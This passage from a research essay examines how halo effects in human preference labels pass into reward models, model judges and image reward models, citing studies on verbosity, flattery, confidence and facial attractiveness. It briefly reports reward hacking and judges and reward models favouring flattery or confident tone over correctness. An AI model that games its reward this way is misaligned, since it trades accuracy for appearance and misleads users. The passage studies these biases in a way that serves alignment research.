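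The experiment with the cat suggests a simple test. Researchers could ask raters which answer does the task better and, separately, which assistant they would rather deal with. When the two judgments differ, the preference label will show which one raters follow.

### How people see chatbots

People seem to judge chatbots by their warmth and competence. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research in which these two traits best predicted the factors that influence trust in AI, with warmth a stronger predictor than competence. It also cites evidence that warm and competent chatbots persuade more people to donate to charity, and that warmth nudges people to accept an AI's answer when they are very uncertain. This last effect resembles Nisbett and Wilson's weak form of the halo effect.

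*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports more mixed evidence. Warmth affected how much people trusted a model and how useful they found it, but a very friendly model that lacked competence seemed less human and frustrated people more. Affective empathy, or sharing the user's feelings, affected how close and similar to the model people felt, but had no significant effect on trust, usefulness or frustration. If a good impression influenced every judgment, affective empathy should have improved those ratings too, although the study may have missed a small effect.

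The paper concludes that trust depends less on warmth than on whether a model seems coherent and reliable. This conflicts with the research cited in *Personalized to Persuade*, perhaps because warmth can predict trust without causing it. People may describe a chatbot as warm because they already trust it. Trust is also an opinion of the assistant, so a person can trust one assistant more and still prefer another's answer.

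### The traits that win votes

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured which traits are associated with the answers people prefer. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare pairs of answers on 40 traits, such as politeness and confidence. For each trait, the model picked the answer that showed more of it or marked the trait as irrelevant to the pair. They then compared the model's choices with people's preferences.

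Their measure, which they call strength, is Cohen's kappa times relevance. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picked one answer as showing more of the trait. Kappa measures how often that answer was also the one people preferred, compared with chance. The toolkit sets chance agreement at one half, so if p is the share of relevant pairs in which people preferred the answer with more of the trait,

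strength = (2p − 1) × relevance.

In a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations from mid-2024, one answer had more structured formatting in 71% of pairs, and people preferred that answer in about 62% of those. Kappa is therefore 0.24 and strength is 0.24 × 0.71, or 0.17. A strength of 0 can mean either that answers rarely differ on a trait or that people are indifferent to it.

The table compares the Arena sample with PRISM and with MultiPref, a dataset in which both experts and non-experts judged each pair.

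| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Verbosity | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Factual correctness | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Confidence | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Friendly tone | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Empathy | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Politeness | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The top four traits suggest someone thorough and sure of the facts, and people favour them in every dataset. The bottom four suggest someone kind and principled, and Arena's voters hardly favour them at all. One answer was more polite than the other in 42% of Arena's pairs, so voters could have favoured politeness, but the more polite answer won only about half of those votes. It won about 70% of such pairs in MultiPref and 63% in PRISM.

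The value of politeness seems to depend on the situation, whereas it should help everywhere if people simply preferred a good character. PRISM focuses on controversial and value-laden subjects, and some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. A considerate tone may be part of a good answer to such prompts but may matter less to an Arena visitor who wants code. The raters and models also differ between the datasets, so the prompts may not fully explain the difference.

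The contrast is clearest for offensiveness. In the Arena sample, the answers differed in offensiveness in only 70 of the 10,000 comparisons, but the more offensive answer won about 87% of those. In MultiPref, the more offensive answer won only about 15% of the time. Many of the Arena voters had probably asked for something rude, such as an insult or a crude joke, and preferred the answer that provided it. In these few cases, they seem to have judged whether the answer did what they wanted rather than whether the assistant was nice.

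Experts should rely less on impressions because they can judge the substance directly. In MultiPref, they favoured the same traits a little less than non-experts did. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. The small gap suggests that most of the preference for longer answers doesn't come from ignorance of the subject, but it doesn't show whether experts liked the extra content or the impression it gave.

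Findeis and colleagues caution that these are correlations. The correlations are also pooled across models, so stronger models may simply have been more polite in one dataset than in another.

### One good-to-bad axis or several

If raters placed each answer on a single scale from good to bad, the favourable traits should all correlate. Findeis and colleagues' analysis of the Arena sample provides some support for this. Answers that Gemini judged more factually correct also tended to be the ones it judged more structured, verbose and confident, with more examples.

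Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that part of this pattern may come from a halo effect in Gemini's labels. In a small check against labels by two of the researchers, limited to cases where the trait was relevant, Gemini's labels matched theirs 95% of the time on which answer was more verbose, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually correct. The two researchers agreed with each other on correctness 90% of the time. If Gemini tends to label neat, confident answers as accurate, these traits would appear more closely related than they are. The strength of 0.11 for people's preference for factual correctness may also partly reflect a preference for answers that look correct.

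The differences between datasets are harder to explain with a single axis. If each trait reflected the same underlying goodness to a fixed degree, and datasets differed only in how much raters cared about it, the kappas for all the traits should rise and fall in proportion. For factual correctness, kappa is 0.51 in MultiPref and 0.35 in the Arena sample, about 31% lower. For politeness, kappa is 0.41 in MultiPref, so the same reduction would give 0.28 in the Arena sample, but the actual figure is 0.01.

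The calculation assumes that politeness and correctness are related in the same way in both datasets, which may be false. Still, the gap is large, and friendliness and empathy show much the same pattern. Two axes fit better: apparent competence, which people favour in all three datasets, and warmth, which they favour in two. These resemble Fiske's dimensions, but that doesn't show that people were thinking about the author, since a reader can want accurate, well-organised text without any view of who wrote it.

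If raters do judge an assistant's character, they need not judge it on a single dimension. The dissertation *Perceiving Different Types of Bad People* presents evidence against a single dimension of moral character. People distinguished four kinds of bad person, whom they saw as differing in morality, competence and sociability. A rater might similarly see one chatbot as manipulative and another as well-meaning but careless, and dislike them for different reasons.

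Traits can also appear together even if people don't reward each of them. Findeis and colleagues compared the experimental Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in Arena with the public version. The experimental version was more verbose, more enthusiastic and more engaging in nearly every pair, with strengths of 0.95 or above for all three traits. In the 2024 votes, enthusiasm had a strength of only 0.03 and active engagement 0.01. Meta may have expected voters in 2025 to like these traits more, or the traits may have come with others it wanted.

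### Trusted but not preferred

In HUMAINE, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, got top scores for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking. Prolific says these models' answers seem careful and clinical, while people tend to prefer answers that feel "alive".

This is some evidence against the idea that moral character dominates impressions of chatbots. If it did, the most trusted models should do well. But "trustworthy" may mean reliable about facts, which is closer to competence than to honesty or good intentions. Prolific also doesn't explain who or what gave the marks. If they came from its language model judge, the finding shows only that people and the judge disagree, not that people passed over models they trusted.

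Prolific also reports that trustworthiness, tone and clarity don't separate the best models from the rest, since users take them for granted. That would limit what HUMAINE can show about character, because honesty can't explain why one model wins if every model seems honest. People might still react strongly to a model they caught lying, as Uhlmann and colleagues' work on revealing acts would suggest.

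Reasoning models may also have lost votes because of delays, which people dislike whatever they think of an assistant's character. Participants complained that one group of models produced words one at a time and very slowly, though they still chose those models for their richer content.

Prolific's explanation is that reasoning models are less engaging. When Prolific controlled for how well each answer achieved the user's goal, the within-model odds ratio fell only from 1.31 to 1.23 for engagement and from 1.21 to 1.17 for fit with the user's situation. People therefore seem to reward engagement for more than its connection with task success, at least when a language model measures both.

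Other models win mainly on manner, while participants call task performance a tie. The tie suggests that liking a model's manner did not produce a halo effect on ratings of substance. Prolific adds that these wins disappear when accuracy decides the vote. That is partly true by definition, because Prolific sorts votes by how participants rated the separate qualities, so a vote decided by accuracy can't also count as one decided by manner.

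Participants described these winners as concise and readable, which are qualities of the text. One said that a model was "more like a person", which sounds like a judgment of character. Another said that an answer "brought me to tears", which may only mean that it was moving, since a text can move readers without giving them an opinion of its author.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of an answer at a time. If readability matters, shorter sentences and a clearer layout should win votes even in an impersonal answer. If engagement matters, a vivid example should help even if it reveals nothing about the assistant. Character would be the better explanation if votes changed when an edit altered only what the assistant seemed to care about, such as whether it mentioned a risk out of concern for the user or only to avoid blame. HUMAINE's data favour engagement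 over trustworthiness, but a judge's engagement score may partly reflect warmth or personality.

### Might the rater's own state matter?

The appeal of a caring manner may also depend on how the rater is feeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under sustained psychological strain come to favour answers that validate feelings immediately and delay practical advice. Nobody has tested this. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from workers who moderate content or label harmful material, and they acknowledge that little direct evidence exists about people who compare chatbots' answers.

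If, as in their example, strain affects 20% of labels and makes a validating answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those cases, that answer's overall chance of winning would rise by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, turning an even contest into 53 to 47. This shift would not average out, because raters would share the bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material. They also expect the trained models to offer validation mostly in replies about crisis, loneliness or loss, whereas a general liking for warmth would raise it on every kind of prompt. The first prediction would test the labels more directly, but only companies that keep each rater's work history could check it. A positive result could also have another cause, because raters who see more distressing prompts also judge different tasks.

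### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test whether raters judge character by showing them an assistant's conduct on one task and then asking them to score its work on another. For example, some raters might watch an assistant that is selling a plane ticket volunteer that a cheaper fare is available, while others watch it hide a fee that the customer has asked about. All the raters would then score the same explanation of a spreadsheet formula, believing that it came from the assistant they had just watched.

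If the second group gives the explanation lower scores, its wording can't be the reason. But watching something unpleasant might put people in a bad mood, and an honest predecessor might make an ordinary answer look worse by comparison. Half of each group should therefore believe that the explanation comes from a different assistant. The effect of character would be

(score after good conduct − score after bad conduct, same assistant) − (the same difference, different assistant).

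If the first difference is 0.6 points and the second is 0.2, then 0.4 points depend on who raters think wrote the answer. Another group should watch an assistant make an honest mistake, such as booking the wrong date, and admit it. This would help distinguish a low opinion of the assistant's morals from a low opinion of its ability.

Lower scores could be rational, since someone who has seen an assistant lie has good reason to doubt its other claims. Raters should therefore run the formula themselves before scoring it. If they see the formula work and still mark it down for correctness, they are showing Nisbett and Wilson's strong form of the halo effect. Raters who give it full marks for correctness but prefer another assistant's equally good answer are judging the assistant's character separately from the correctness of its answer.

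Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, used a fairly similar design, but with people. In their second study, 150 students, nearly all women, read notes about a man who had supposedly taken part in an earlier experiment. In one version, observers reported that he had cheated to win money. In another, he had turned down a chance to cheat, and the third didn't mention cheating. On a ten-point scale, the students rated his general competence at 5.64 on average when he had cheated, 6.75 when he had refused, and 6.74 when the notes didn't mention cheating.

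The cheating lowered ratings even on tasks unrelated to the experiment, but it had more effect on tasks that involved other people, such as leading a group or working in a team, than on driving or studying for exams. Stellar and Willer suggest this is because immoral people seem to lack social intelligence. In another of their studies, the effect disappeared when they described the person as highly socially intelligent. If this explanation applies to chatbots, dishonesty should lower ratings of a chatbot's relationship advice more than ratings of its code.

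They argue that a halo can't fully explain the result, because the result held after they controlled for how much the students liked the man. But with this control, the notes explained 5% of the variation in general competence, down from 12%, so much of the effect overlapped with liking. A single question about liking is also an imperfect measure of someone's overall impression, and whatever it misses could account for some of the remaining 5%.

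The students never saw the man's work, so they had to guess how competent he was. A cheat may also be less able, since people sometimes cheat because they can't do a task. Landy and Sigall's students did read the essay, but the experiment varied the author's looks rather than her conduct. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that an assistant's bad behaviour would lower ratings of an identical answer, but neither shows that it would.

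People may also be unaware of this influence. In Stellar and Willer's pilot study, 82% of 98 participants said that private misconduct was irrelevant to how well a doctor, a waiter and an engineer did their jobs. In a later study, 490 other people rated workers' competence at an average of 4.57 out of 10 after reading that the workers had behaved immorally outside work, and 7.40 after reading about moral behaviour. Asking raters whether character affects their scores would therefore be a poor substitute for the experiment.

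Other research varies what readers believe about who wrote a text. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* finds that people see a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the human sender's moral character. This finding is about inferring character from a text. An experiment to decide whether raters judge the assistant's character or the answer would test the reverse, whether a reader's opinion of the author changes the score they give the text. The finding also concerns a human sender, so it does not show how much character people attribute to the AI.

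Arena's voters, having already seen one model's answers in a chat, favoured later answers from models made by the same company. But the later answers may have won because they continued in a familiar style, and nobody had deliberately varied the quality of the earlier ones.

An experiment to settle the question would probably need more people than Stellar and Willer's. In their study, ratings of general competence differed by 0.75 standard deviations between the cheat and the man with no information. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups requires about 16/d² people in each, or about 28 for an effect of this size. But raters have less to guess about when they can read and test an answer, so the effect may be much smaller. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would require 400 people per group, and comparing the effect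 between same and different assistants would double that to 800 in each of four groups.

Testing raters with one episode of bad behaviour might also overstate its effect in ordinary use. *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character* (2024) reports that people seem to average the relevant information they have about someone into an overall judgment. A single lie would then matter less after twenty honest conversations than after one. The experiment should therefore vary how much good behaviour raters see, as well as whether they see any bad behaviour.

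Even a large effect would not apply equally to all preference data. A rater who compares two unlabelled answers to a single prompt can infer character only from those answers. A HUMAINE participant exchanges at least three messages with each model, and a regular user may have months of experience with one. Opinions of character therefore have more opportunity to influence labels from longer conversations than from isolated pairs.

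## What reward models and model judges learn from such labels

A reward model receives a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice, but nothing about the rater's earlier experience with the assistant. A grudge from a previous conversation therefore only adds noise to the training data. An impression can bias the reward if it comes from something in the text, such as a confident tone, because the model can learn that raters tend to prefer answers with this feature.

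### How a cue gains weight

The reward model is trained to predict every choice from a single score for each answer. Correctness is hard to learn this way because it looks different in every answer. Learning why the sky is blue doesn't help a model check a spreadsheet formula. Confident phrasing looks much the same in both cases, so thousands of unrelated pairs can train the model to score it higher.

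In a hypothetical dataset, every pair contains a right answer and a wrong one, and one sounds confident and the other hesitant. The confident answer is right in 80% of pairs. The raters ignore tone and choose the right answer 90% of the time, so the confident answer wins in 74% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

If the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it learns to score right answers 2.20 points higher (the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1) and gives no weight to a confident tone. If it can't, tone is the only feature it can use to predict the labels, and it minimises its loss by scoring confident answers 1.05 points higher (the natural logarithm of 0.74/0.26).

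Relying on confidence works as long as the confident answers are also the correct ones. But when two answers are equally correct, this reward model still predicts that 74% of raters will choose the confident one, although they would split evenly. When the confident answer is wrong and the hesitant one is right, it still predicts that 74% will choose the confident answer, although only 10% would.

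Now suppose that the raters do have a halo effect. They choose the right answer 95% of the time when it sounds confident, but only 60% of the time when it sounds hesitant. If a is the number of points for being right and b is the number for sounding confident, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

a + b = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94,

a − b = log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41,

so b is 1.27. Even a reward model that can check every fact now rewards confidence, because raters do. The table shows the chance that a confident answer beats an equally correct hesitant one.

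| | Raters' actual choices | Reward model that can check facts | Reward model that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters ignore tone | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| Raters have a halo effect | 78% | 78% | 84% |

A reward model that can check facts learns the raters' bias towards confident answers, while one that can't becomes more biased than the raters. Even if raters ignored tone, a model that can't check facts would still favour confident answers 74% of the time. Better fact-checking would only reduce its bias to the raters' level.

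Training a policy on this reward makes the problem worse, because a language model can learn to sound confident far more easily than it can learn to be right. Confidence then stops being a sign of correctness, but the reward model still rewards it just as much.

### Do reward models copy raters' bias or enlarge it?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each cue, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to show more of the cue, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

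All four reward models in the test had learned from Skywork, a public collection of 80,000 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also checked 2,500 of those pairs to see how often an answer with a cue had beaten an answer without it. The table compares these training data with the test for three of the cues.

| Cue | Share of wins in the training data | Share preferred by people in the test | Share scored higher by reward models in the test |
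|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 46% | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Lists | 65.5% | About the same as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |

Whether reward models enlarge the bias depends on the cue and on which people we compare them with. For lists, the models roughly matched the people in the test. For jargon, they picked the less-liked version more than twice as often as those people did, but slightly less often than it had won in the training data. The models may have copied the training labels fairly faithfully, while the people in the test had different tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason, that people notice a cue more when it is the main difference between two answers.

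Length is the odd case. Longer answers lost slightly more often than they won in the training data, yet the reward models usually scored them higher. Amplifying the data's slight bias against length would not produce this result. Perhaps the longer answers in the training data had other faults, and the models learned to reward length where those faults were absent. The rewrites may also have added useful content. In one example, the longer version of some exercise advice adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day.

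Some of the bias may not come from the labels. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that different reward models gave the same text and concluded that the models appear to inherit quirks from their base language models. The statistical support is weak (p < 0.10), but this possibility means that a bias in a reward model doesn't prove a bias in its raters.

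Across all five cues, the reward models' preferences differed from the majority human preference in 39.4% of pairs. Not all of this difference, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call miscalibration, is due to the cues. For flattery, the rate was 40.6%, even though the reward models scored the flattering version higher slightly less often than people chose it. The models evidently favoured flattery in different pairs than people did, rather than overvaluing it. A better measure of bias is the gap between how often the models scored the version with the cue higher and how often people chose it, which averaged 20.5 percentage points.

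To reduce the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed a given cue. They had GPT-4o add the cue to the losing answer, kept the original label, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

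The method failed on some cues, which the averages don't show. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The method probably caused these increases, because it adds each cue only to losing answers. A model trained this way learns to penalize lists, when it should learn to give them little weight either way. Adding the cues to some winning answers too might avoid this.

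The researchers then combined the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, which had worked best. The resulting models scored the longer version higher in 45.2% of pairs, still well above the 33.7% in which people preferred it. For jargon, the rate fell to just over 23%, close to the 20.9% for people. So developers can remove much of a bias if they know which cue to look for.

None of the five cues is confidence or warmth, however, and the test can't show whether a halo effect influenced the original raters' choices.

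### Reward models with a separate score for each quality

Some reward models produce several scores, such as one for correctness and another for verbosity. Developers train these on attribute ratings like those in HelpSteer2, usually by minimising the squared difference between each score and its rating. Separate scores don't keep a rater's overall impression of a response out of the correctness score if that impression already affected the correctness ratings.

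In a common design, the language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, f, and each score is a weighted sum of those numbers. If we hold f fixed, the weights that minimise the squared error for a rating r are

w = Σ⁻¹E[f r],

where E is the average over all answers and Σ is E[f fᵀ], which describes how the numbers in f vary together. Suppose each rating is the sum of true quality, the rater's impression and random noise, as in the earlier model of halo. The weights for correctness and clarity are then

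w(correctness) = Σ⁻¹E[f × true correctness] + Σ⁻¹E[f × impression],

w(clarity) = Σ⁻¹E[f × true clarity] + Σ⁻¹E[f × impression].

The noise disappears because nothing in the answer predicts it. The last term is the same in both lines, so the part of the impression that the text predicts adds the same amount to every score.

This can make the scores correlate more strongly than the ratings did. In the earlier example, noise hid a halo by lowering the correlation between the ratings to 0.27, slightly below the true correlation of 0.30. A reward model that predicts everything except the noise would produce scores that correlate at 0.8/1.5, or 0.53. But if each rater's impression were personal and unrelated to the text, the model would not predict it either, and the correlation would be 0.30.

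Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model together in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained one output on Skywork's preference labels to give an overall score, and several others on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. Each output was a weighted sum of the same features f, so training one could improve the others.

They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without writing better answers. In one test, they sampled up to 405 answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest reward and scored it with a larger reward model. Joint training beat the other methods they tried, including one that scored length separately from quality. Using the overall score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the scores for the separate qualities. But the larger reward model was also trained on preference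 data, so if both models reward the same impression, the test would count it as a real improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the overall score works so well alone. If r_s is an answer's overall score and r_m is the average of its scores for the separate qualities, then

r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε,

where c and ε are constants that don't depend on the answer. A high overall score therefore guarantees a certain average quality. The theorem assumes that the numbers in f are bounded, that they vary in every direction, and that the attribute ratings have, in total, a non-negative relation to the overall preference. Zhang and colleagues defend the last assumption on the grounds that a chosen answer should normally have higher ratings.

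The assumption is reasonable, but a halo would satisfy it just as well as true quality. The theorem also limits only the average, so an answer with a high overall score could be very clear and quite wrong. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small, because if f is bounded, both scores are bounded too, and a large enough ε would make the inequality hold for any two such scores.

Another question is whether reward models represent the qualities separately in their internal activations. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict six qualities from the activations of trained reward models: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If a classifier can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the reward model must carry some information about correctness.

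On the easier version of the test, one of the best reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 79.6% accuracy, against 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model. Its lead was 10.5 percentage points for harmlessness but only 3.2 for correctness. No reward model ranked high on every quality. A different reward model, built on a small Gemma model, scored 74.5% for correctness, tied for the highest in the main results, but only 54.5% for harmlessness.

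The uneven results suggest that reward models represent more than a single overall rating of how good an answer is. But the harmlessness labels came from a different dataset from the rest, so a model may do badly on them because the prompts are unfamiliar. The other five qualities came from the first HelpSteer dataset, where ratings of helpfulness and correctness were closely correlated. Huo and colleagues tested each quality on its own, so their classifiers for helpfulness and correctness could both have relied on the same general impression. Testing the classifiers on answers that are correct but unhelpful, or helpful in tone but wrong, would show whether the model distinguishes the two qualities.

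A classifier also shows only that information is present in a reward model, not that the score depends on it. Huo and colleagues tried to address this by measuring how close each answer's internal representation was to those of groups of answers that share a rating. Some answers were far from all the groups, which might mean that their reward depended on something other than the six qualities. When the researchers left these answers out of a policy's training, its win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Leaving out the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. The rewards for these answers were therefore probably less reliable, but the cause could be an overall impression, an unfamiliar topic or something else.

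### Halo tests on model judges

Developers who replace raters with a model judge avoid individual raters' moods and tastes, but not necessarily the halo effect. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, three model judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people did so about 50% of the time. The judges were more biased toward flattery than the reward models were, although a preference for flattery need not involve a halo effect.

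*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) included the first large test of the halo effect itself in language models, as part of a broader study of how they make decisions. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues gave 20 models a series of management problems, each in two versions that differed only in a detail meant to trigger one of 30 biases. The score is usually the difference between the model's two answers divided by the larger one, so answers of 6 and 4 on a seven-point scale would give 0.33.

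The halo effect averaged 0.34, ranging from 0.14 for the smallest Llama to 0.53 for one version of WizardLM-2. A program that answered at random scored −0.02. The models are now old, and they were role-playing as managers rather than scoring chatbots' answers. But the study shows that the effect was common in models from many developers.

In a newer experiment, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* asked a language model to judge as an investor which of two business models was more likely to succeed. The researchers added a sentence saying that a named person backed one of them. Compared with an unknown name (one of the paper's authors), Peter Thiel's name shifted the model's choices by 12.7 percentage points and Elon Musk's by 13.2. The paper calls this a halo effect because fame in one area appears to affect a judgment about something else.

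However, the question concerned the business's success, and an investor might reasonably expect a famous backer's money and connections to help with that. If the backer's name changed the mark for a separate quality, such as how clearly the founders had written their plan, that would be better evidence of a halo.

The result is also preliminary. The experiment used one pair of business models and 20 answers for each name, and some rewordings that kept the question's meaning shifted the choices more than the names did. But the two famous names had almost the same effect, which would be a coincidence if the shift came only from sensitivity to wording.

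A halo is most likely to matter for training when a model judge scores several criteria at once, as judges often do. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges tend to give similar scores on every criterion even when an answer is objectively weaker on some of them. The tendency was clearest when judges used rubrics with several scales, for example to mark creative writing. True halo can't explain the similar scores, because the answers' quality really did differ across criteria, but the judges may have failed to tell the criteria apart.

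It is less clear whether model judges show more halo than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models on public collections of student essays. An analysis specified in advance first suggested that the models' halo was at least as strong as that of trained human markers. But it compared scores from different marking schemes, and the criteria in some schemes are naturally more closely related than in others. When the researchers compared models and people on the same scheme, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the human markers. The researchers consider the question open.

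One precaution is to ask the judge about one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main tests to avoid halo effects, and also runs its judges on whole rubrics for comparison. Separate questions stop a judge from adjusting its mark for clarity to fit the mark it just gave for correctness. But the judge still reads the whole answer each time, as separate human raters do, so its overall impression could still affect each mark.

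Some researchers instead check whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores for the separate criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which those scores explained 10% to 74% of the variation in the verdict, depending on the judge. The paper treats the unexplained part as implicit bias. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) uses the same term for a judge's values that are independent of its instructions or conflict with them.

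How well a judge's criterion scores explain its overall verdict is a poor test for a halo, and may even favor judges that have one. If a judge forms one opinion and copies it into every criterion, its scores will explain its verdict perfectly, while a judge that considers each criterion separately but gives somewhat random verdicts will look biased. A low figure can show that the verdict depends on something outside the rubric, or on chance, but a high figure doesn't mean that the scores are independent of each other.

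A model judge that writes out its reasons can pick the same answer as human raters for flawed reasons, and a developer who checks only the choice will miss this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such judges' critiques with the ones human raters wrote for HelpSteer3. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same answer as the raters, its critique was flawed 26.1% of the time. The figure was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for one small model. In an example about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge and the human critique prefer the same answer, but the judge calls both answers accurate and bases its choice on structure, while the human critique says the other answer contains historical errors.

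In one study, rewarding model judges for matching human critiques as well as human choices made both their critiques and their choices more accurate. But the method counts a critique as sound if it resembles the human one. If a rater chose an answer for its tone but sincerely cited its accuracy, the judge would learn to cite accuracy too.

### Attractive faces, from votes to images

The most complete evidence of a halo effect passing from people into a trained system concerns images rather than text. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) studies systems that draw a picture from a written description. Developers improve these systems with votes and reward models, much as they do chatbots.

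First, 47 people ranked sets of four faces, all presented as AI-made. Two faces in each set were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. The participants then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face looked. Comparing only the two photographs in each set removes the difference between real and artificial images.

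People tended to rank the photograph of the more attractive face higher, whether they were asked to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger for aesthetic preference, where it is hardly a mistake, since people may reasonably prefer a face they find attractive. Only the fidelity rankings suggest a halo effect. Even there, some photographs may have been sharper or better lit, which could both raise their ranking and make the face look more attractive. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

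To estimate how much this could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate contests between two sets of images. When artificial images of more attractive faces competed against photographs of less attractive ones, the artificial images led by about 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of votes. When the photographs showed the more attractive faces, they led by only about 12 points.

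The difference in average attractiveness was 33.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first contest but only 9.8 in the second. If the lead grows in proportion to that difference, the two results imply that about 105 points of the 124-point lead came from attractiveness and 19 from a general preference for the artificial images. This is a rough estimate from two contests, but it suggests that attractiveness mattered much more than whether the image was real.

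The researchers then tested whether reward models have the same bias. They used software to vary 40 features of 100 faces one at a time, including age, hair colour and attractiveness, which gave 16,000 images. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, at between 0.49 and 0.68. It wasn't among the top five features for either of the two comparison models trained without such data. One of these was CLIP, which matches images to text and is the starting point for many of the preference models. That makes it more likely that the bias came from the preference data than from CLIP.

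Software that makes a face more attractive may also make the picture cleaner, so Mannering and colleagues tested one of the reward models, HPSv3, on two sets of real photographs. Its scores still correlated with attractiveness, at 0.35 in both sets.

The fifth preference model, ImageReward, had a correlation of only 0.30, and none when each image came with a detailed caption. Its raters were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image matched the text. They also described each image and scored its quality before ranking. These steps may have kept their attention on the task, which would be encouraging for chatbot developers, but we can't tell from one model which step helped, or whether any did.

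A simple correction also worked fairly well. The researchers adjusted each score for the face's predicted attractiveness, choosing an adjustment that kept both the change to the score and its remaining information about attractiveness as small as possible. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Like Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining, this method requires knowing which feature to correct for.

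In the last step, Mannering and colleagues trained two image generators on rewards from preference models, and the generated faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. This is stronger causal evidence than the correlations, because the researchers could compare each generator before and after training. The link from votes to reward models is less certain, because the models had learned from other people's votes, not those of the 47 participants.

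In one test, researchers gave image generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the random starting point over 20 steps to raise the reward. With PixArt-α, the predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model received the prompt along with the image and should have favoured unattractive faces, but its bias toward attractive ones outweighed the prompt.

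## How a shared impression in the reward could favour one persona

The image generators drew more attractive faces even when the prompt asked for unattractive ones. Similarly, a chatbot could come to show the same manner on every task if its reward includes an impression that raters value regardless of the request. The argument is mostly arithmetic, but it depends on several assumptions about raters and models.

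### How small pushes add up

Suppose the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = a × q(x, y) + b × g(y),

where q is how well the answer does its task, g is how good an impression it makes, and a and b are weights. The impression doesn't depend on the prompt in this formula, so a given manner earns as much in a recipe as in a legal letter.

A developer trains a chatbot on 1,000 prompts, 100 from each of ten types of task, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. To keep things simple, the model has one shared parameter, which makes it sound warmer and surer on every prompt, and ten task-specific parameters, each of which improves its answers to one type of task. Training moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which is how fast the total reward rises as that parameter increases. If a unit increase in the shared parameter raises g by 1 on every prompt, and a unit increase in a task-specific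 parameter raises q by 1 on its own 100 prompts, the pushes are

shared parameter: 1,000 × 0.2 = 200,

each task-specific parameter: 100 × 0.8 = 80.

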